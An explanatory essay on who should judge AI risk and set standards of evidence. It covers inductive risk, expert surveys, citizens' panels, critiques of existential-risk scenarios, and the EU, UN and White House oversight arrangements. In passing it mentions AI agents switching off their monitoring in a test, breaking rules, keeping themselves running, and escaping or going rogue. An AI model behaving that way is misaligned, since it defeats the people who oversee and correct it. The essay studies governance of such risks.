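| Pass mark | Dangerous agents let through | Harmless agents turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 10 |
| Strict | 1 | 100 |

The strict mark stops four more dangerous agents and turns away 90 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if letting one dangerous agent through is at least 22.5 times as bad as turning one harmless agent away. Engineers can measure every number in the table, but they have no special knowledge of how much worse one mistake is than the other. The two mistakes also harm different people. A dangerous agent might flood a town, while turning away harmless ones might raise everybody's water bills.

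Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 5 per cent is the right figure. A scientist can avoid most of this problem by reporting a range, such as 0.1 to 20 per cent, but a range this wide leaves nearly the whole decision to others.

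Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that these judgements arise even earlier, when scientists describe what they see. Three groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides from rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical. Dioxin looks more dangerous when more of the borderline slides are counted as tumours. People who read the transcripts of AI agents face the same problem when it is unclear whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule.

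For Douglas, values can affect how much evidence a person requires, but they are not evidence themselves, so scientists may not believe whatever suits their values. An official who dreads a blackout may reasonably order an override after one worrying test, but that dread is no reason to report the test as worse than it was.

### Companies and scientists

Any group that might make these decisions can be judged by what it knows, what it stands to gain and what right it has to decide for other people.

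AI companies usually know most about their own systems. Nobody outside OpenAI could have read the July agents' reasoning without the company's permission. But companies can gain from both alarm and reassurance. Alarm makes a product sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford, while reassurance keeps the product on sale. An executive's opinion about the probability of a disaster is therefore hard to interpret, and the company's records are much more useful. A company may decide which risks to run with its own money, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Companies' knowledge of their own systems is a good reason to make them hand over evidence, but not to let them decide how much evidence is enough.

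Independent scientists have less to gain from a particular answer, though they have grants to win and old predictions to defend. They also disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to keep themselves running, and the least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

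That result shows that someone can be an expert on building AI without having considered the main argument about losing control of it. It doesn't show that the worried experts are right, because people who already worry are more likely to read about the subject. Scientists are still the best people to estimate probabilities, but a government should ask for the spread of their answers and the reasons behind them, not only the median.

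### Agencies, legislators and courts

Security agencies may know things nobody else does, as Donald Latham did when President Reagan asked about *WarGames*. They also have an interest in threats that justify their budgets, and outsiders often can't check their claims. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the US government and the companies that had signed the accord repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be true, but "immediate" and "widespread" contain a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, and a citizen who would tolerate less can't tell from the assessment how much danger there is.

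Legislators have the strongest claim to set the standard of evidence and choose the rule, because voters can remove them. But many know little about AI, and Congress closed its advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Legislators also need campaign money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

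Courts routinely decide how much evidence is enough. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the government hadn't shown that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit. Under the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol fumes significant. The opinion left the government to choose a threshold between these, and allowed it to make cautious assumptions that risk too much protection rather than too little.

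The justices were interpreting a statute, so Congress could have chosen a different standard. Judges are good at making both sides produce evidence and answer each other's objections. But they must wait for somebody to bring a case, and many cases start only after someone has been hurt.

### What citizens say when someone asks them

Surveys suggest that the public and experts disagree about AI's prospects but share a concern that the government may regulate it too little. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found through AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more that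 the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The surveys date from 2024, and opinions may have changed since the incidents of 2026. Even so, they show why a government shouldn't assume that people who disagree about AI's future also disagree about how to regulate it.

A survey records what people think before they have heard much about a subject, whereas the organisers of a citizens' assembly choose people by lottery, give them time to question experts and ask them for joint recommendations. A small British experiment of this kind took place in autumn 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, brought together 11 people chosen to reflect the population of England. They attended public events around the summit, questioned speakers and discussed what they had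 heard with professional facilitators. Among other things, this People's Panel on AI asked for a global body that included citizens as well as governments and companies, a central place for citizens in British decisions about AI, and training to help people through changes at work.

A panel of eleven people is too small to represent a country. Connected by Data, which organised it, also wants the greater public participation that the panel recommended, so it would be useful to see whether a panel with different organisers reached the same conclusion. The panel didn't try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and had no good way to do so. A citizens' assembly is better suited to a question like the pass mark for the water pumps. Its members could hear from townspeople and bill payers, compare the two rows of the table and say whether rejecting one dangerous agent is worth rejecting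 22.5 harmless ones.

### The complaint about a narrow group

Some critics think that a small group decides which AI scenarios everybody else discusses. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the best-known version of this argument in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both were researchers on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse. They argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian approach", an ethical theory that values a future full of advanced technology and enormous numbers of people. They called its supporters "an unrepresentative, powerful minority". They wanted the field to study extinction separately from that theory and to include people with other values.

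Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, make the same complaint about other camps. They compare manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen of a16z, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development, Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and DAIR focuses on harm to marginalised communities. They find that all three manifestos present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writer's solution, whether that is a global off switch, free markets or community control. This narrows the range of policies that people consider.

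The comparison is useful because it includes the opponents of rogue-AI stories, but Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse only one text from each camp, and they acknowledge that they don't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. "Deterministic" also seems too strong. A doctor who says that an infection will spread unless the patient takes antibiotics isn't claiming that the future is fixed. The patient should ask whether the diagnosis is correct and whether another drug would work, and readers can similarly ask whether MIRI is right about the danger and whether another response would work.

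For *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil searched two databases and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed what an out-of-control AI would depend on, such as chips, electricity and investment. Many gave probabilities or dates, and Bareis and colleagues share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that such numbers get more trust than they deserve. The claims vary widely. One paper suggests that a certain type of AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent, while another concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

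Bareis and colleagues also claim that such scenarios already influence politics. They cite a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction, and SB 1047, which an AI safety organisation helped draft. These examples come from the paper's introduction, not from its review of the 81 papers, and SB 1047 shows limited influence at best, because Governor Newsom vetoed it. They also say that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of US policymaking. This is hard to believe of Andreessen, whose manifesto, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, associates cautious critics with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, or of Vance, who dismissed the Skynet story outright.

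Lists of names are better evidence that the group is narrow. Yoshua Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, and belongs to the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the EU's AI Act. Charlotte Stix, the first author of Apollo Research's study of loss of control, is also on that panel. Two people who wrote *AI 2027* advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios. This overlap may only mean that few people have worked on the subject for long. But if these people share a blind spot, it will appear in several reports that seem separate.

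### What the source of a scenario can settle

A scenario's source doesn't determine whether it is true. If a billionaire with odd views about the far future funds a test in which an agent switches off its monitoring, other researchers can repeat the test. People can also oppose human extinction without caring about trillions of future people, since it would kill everyone alive now.

Some people also benefit when scenarios are dismissed. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that would have to obey new rules. Hindustan Times reports that Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns about AI, while his government wanted the technology to expand quickly. Neither fact shows that the scenarios are right. But anyone who rejects warnings because of who benefits from them would also have to reject reassurances for the same reason, and so could accept neither.

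The critics' argument is much stronger when it is about which scenarios get written, because people can only check a scenario that someone has thought of. If all the writers worry about agents that escape from laboratories, testing their scenarios more carefully won't produce one about an agent that overcharges poor households. The remedy is to invite different writers, such as grid engineers, nurses and people harmed by automated decisions.

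Oldenburg and Papyshev would keep worst cases as hypotheses to test and debate, but otherwise base policy on observable harms. They compare this to nuclear safety, where regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They acknowledge the objection that a catastrophe caused by AI might leave nobody to learn from it, and reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. That is true of the 2026 incidents, but people would observe the same thing before a failure they couldn't correct. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

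### Who may raise an alarm, and who must answer it

Three existing arrangements give someone outside an AI company a role in judging its risks. They differ most in what happens after that person raises a concern.

| | Who may raise a scenario | Who must answer | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The panel, through a "qualified alert" | The company, if the European Commission formally demands information | The Commission, which may decide not to act; EU courts can review its decisions |
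| UN scientific panel | The panel, in its reports | Nobody | Any government, by ignoring the report |
| White House accord | The company's internal team and external auditor | The company, under the eye of a committee of its board | The company itself |

The EU panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the panel can send the office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model belongs in the category with systemic risk. The panel must give facts and reasons, so a story alone wouldn't be enough. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission began using some of these powers without an alert. Mondaq's *The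 European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some about safety and outside testing.

EU governments insisted on national quotas for the panel. Each country normally gets at least one expert, and 48 of the 60 seats go to people from the EU and four associated countries. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, objected in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that small countries might not have suitable specialists, and that the Commission should choose the best researchers wherever they come from. This is a good argument when the task is estimating probabilities, since nationality doesn't make anyone better at it. Quotas make more sense for choosing scenarios, because people from different countries may worry about different things.

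Some other people can also raise concerns. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge of AI companies, and another for firms that build products on another company's model. The complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the special duties of general-purpose model providers, which include assessing the risk of loss of control. A hospital patient who notices an AI agent ignoring the nurses therefore can't use it to report that the model's provider neglected those duties.

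The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI represents many more countries but has much less power. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. The panel summarises existing research in a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. It can't demand companies' records, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI, which, read strictly, would rule out scenarios about military systems such as Skynet. Its advantage is that it gives countries with no AI industry an assessment that neither American companies nor the European Commission wrote.

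Under a voluntary White House accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. CNA reports that they promised to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and would aim for the committees to review compliance by the end of January 2027. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, but according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

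The companies choose and pay the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the worry has a precedent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, and a year later the accounts turned out to be badly misleading. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

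The accord also leaves the standard of evidence to the companies, which have agreed to meet regularly and set standards together. An independent committee of directors can resist a chief executive, but its job is to look after the company and its shareholders, and many of the people a runaway agent might harm are neither customers nor shareholders. Governments may fill some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

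None of the three arrangements obliges anyone to explain publicly why they rejected a warning. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations it can't enforce. But when it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would let the EU's panel or a company's auditor raise a scenario without also deciding what to do about it. The Commission or the company could still refuse to act, but it would have to say whether it thought the scenario too improbable, the evidence too weak or the remedy too expensive.
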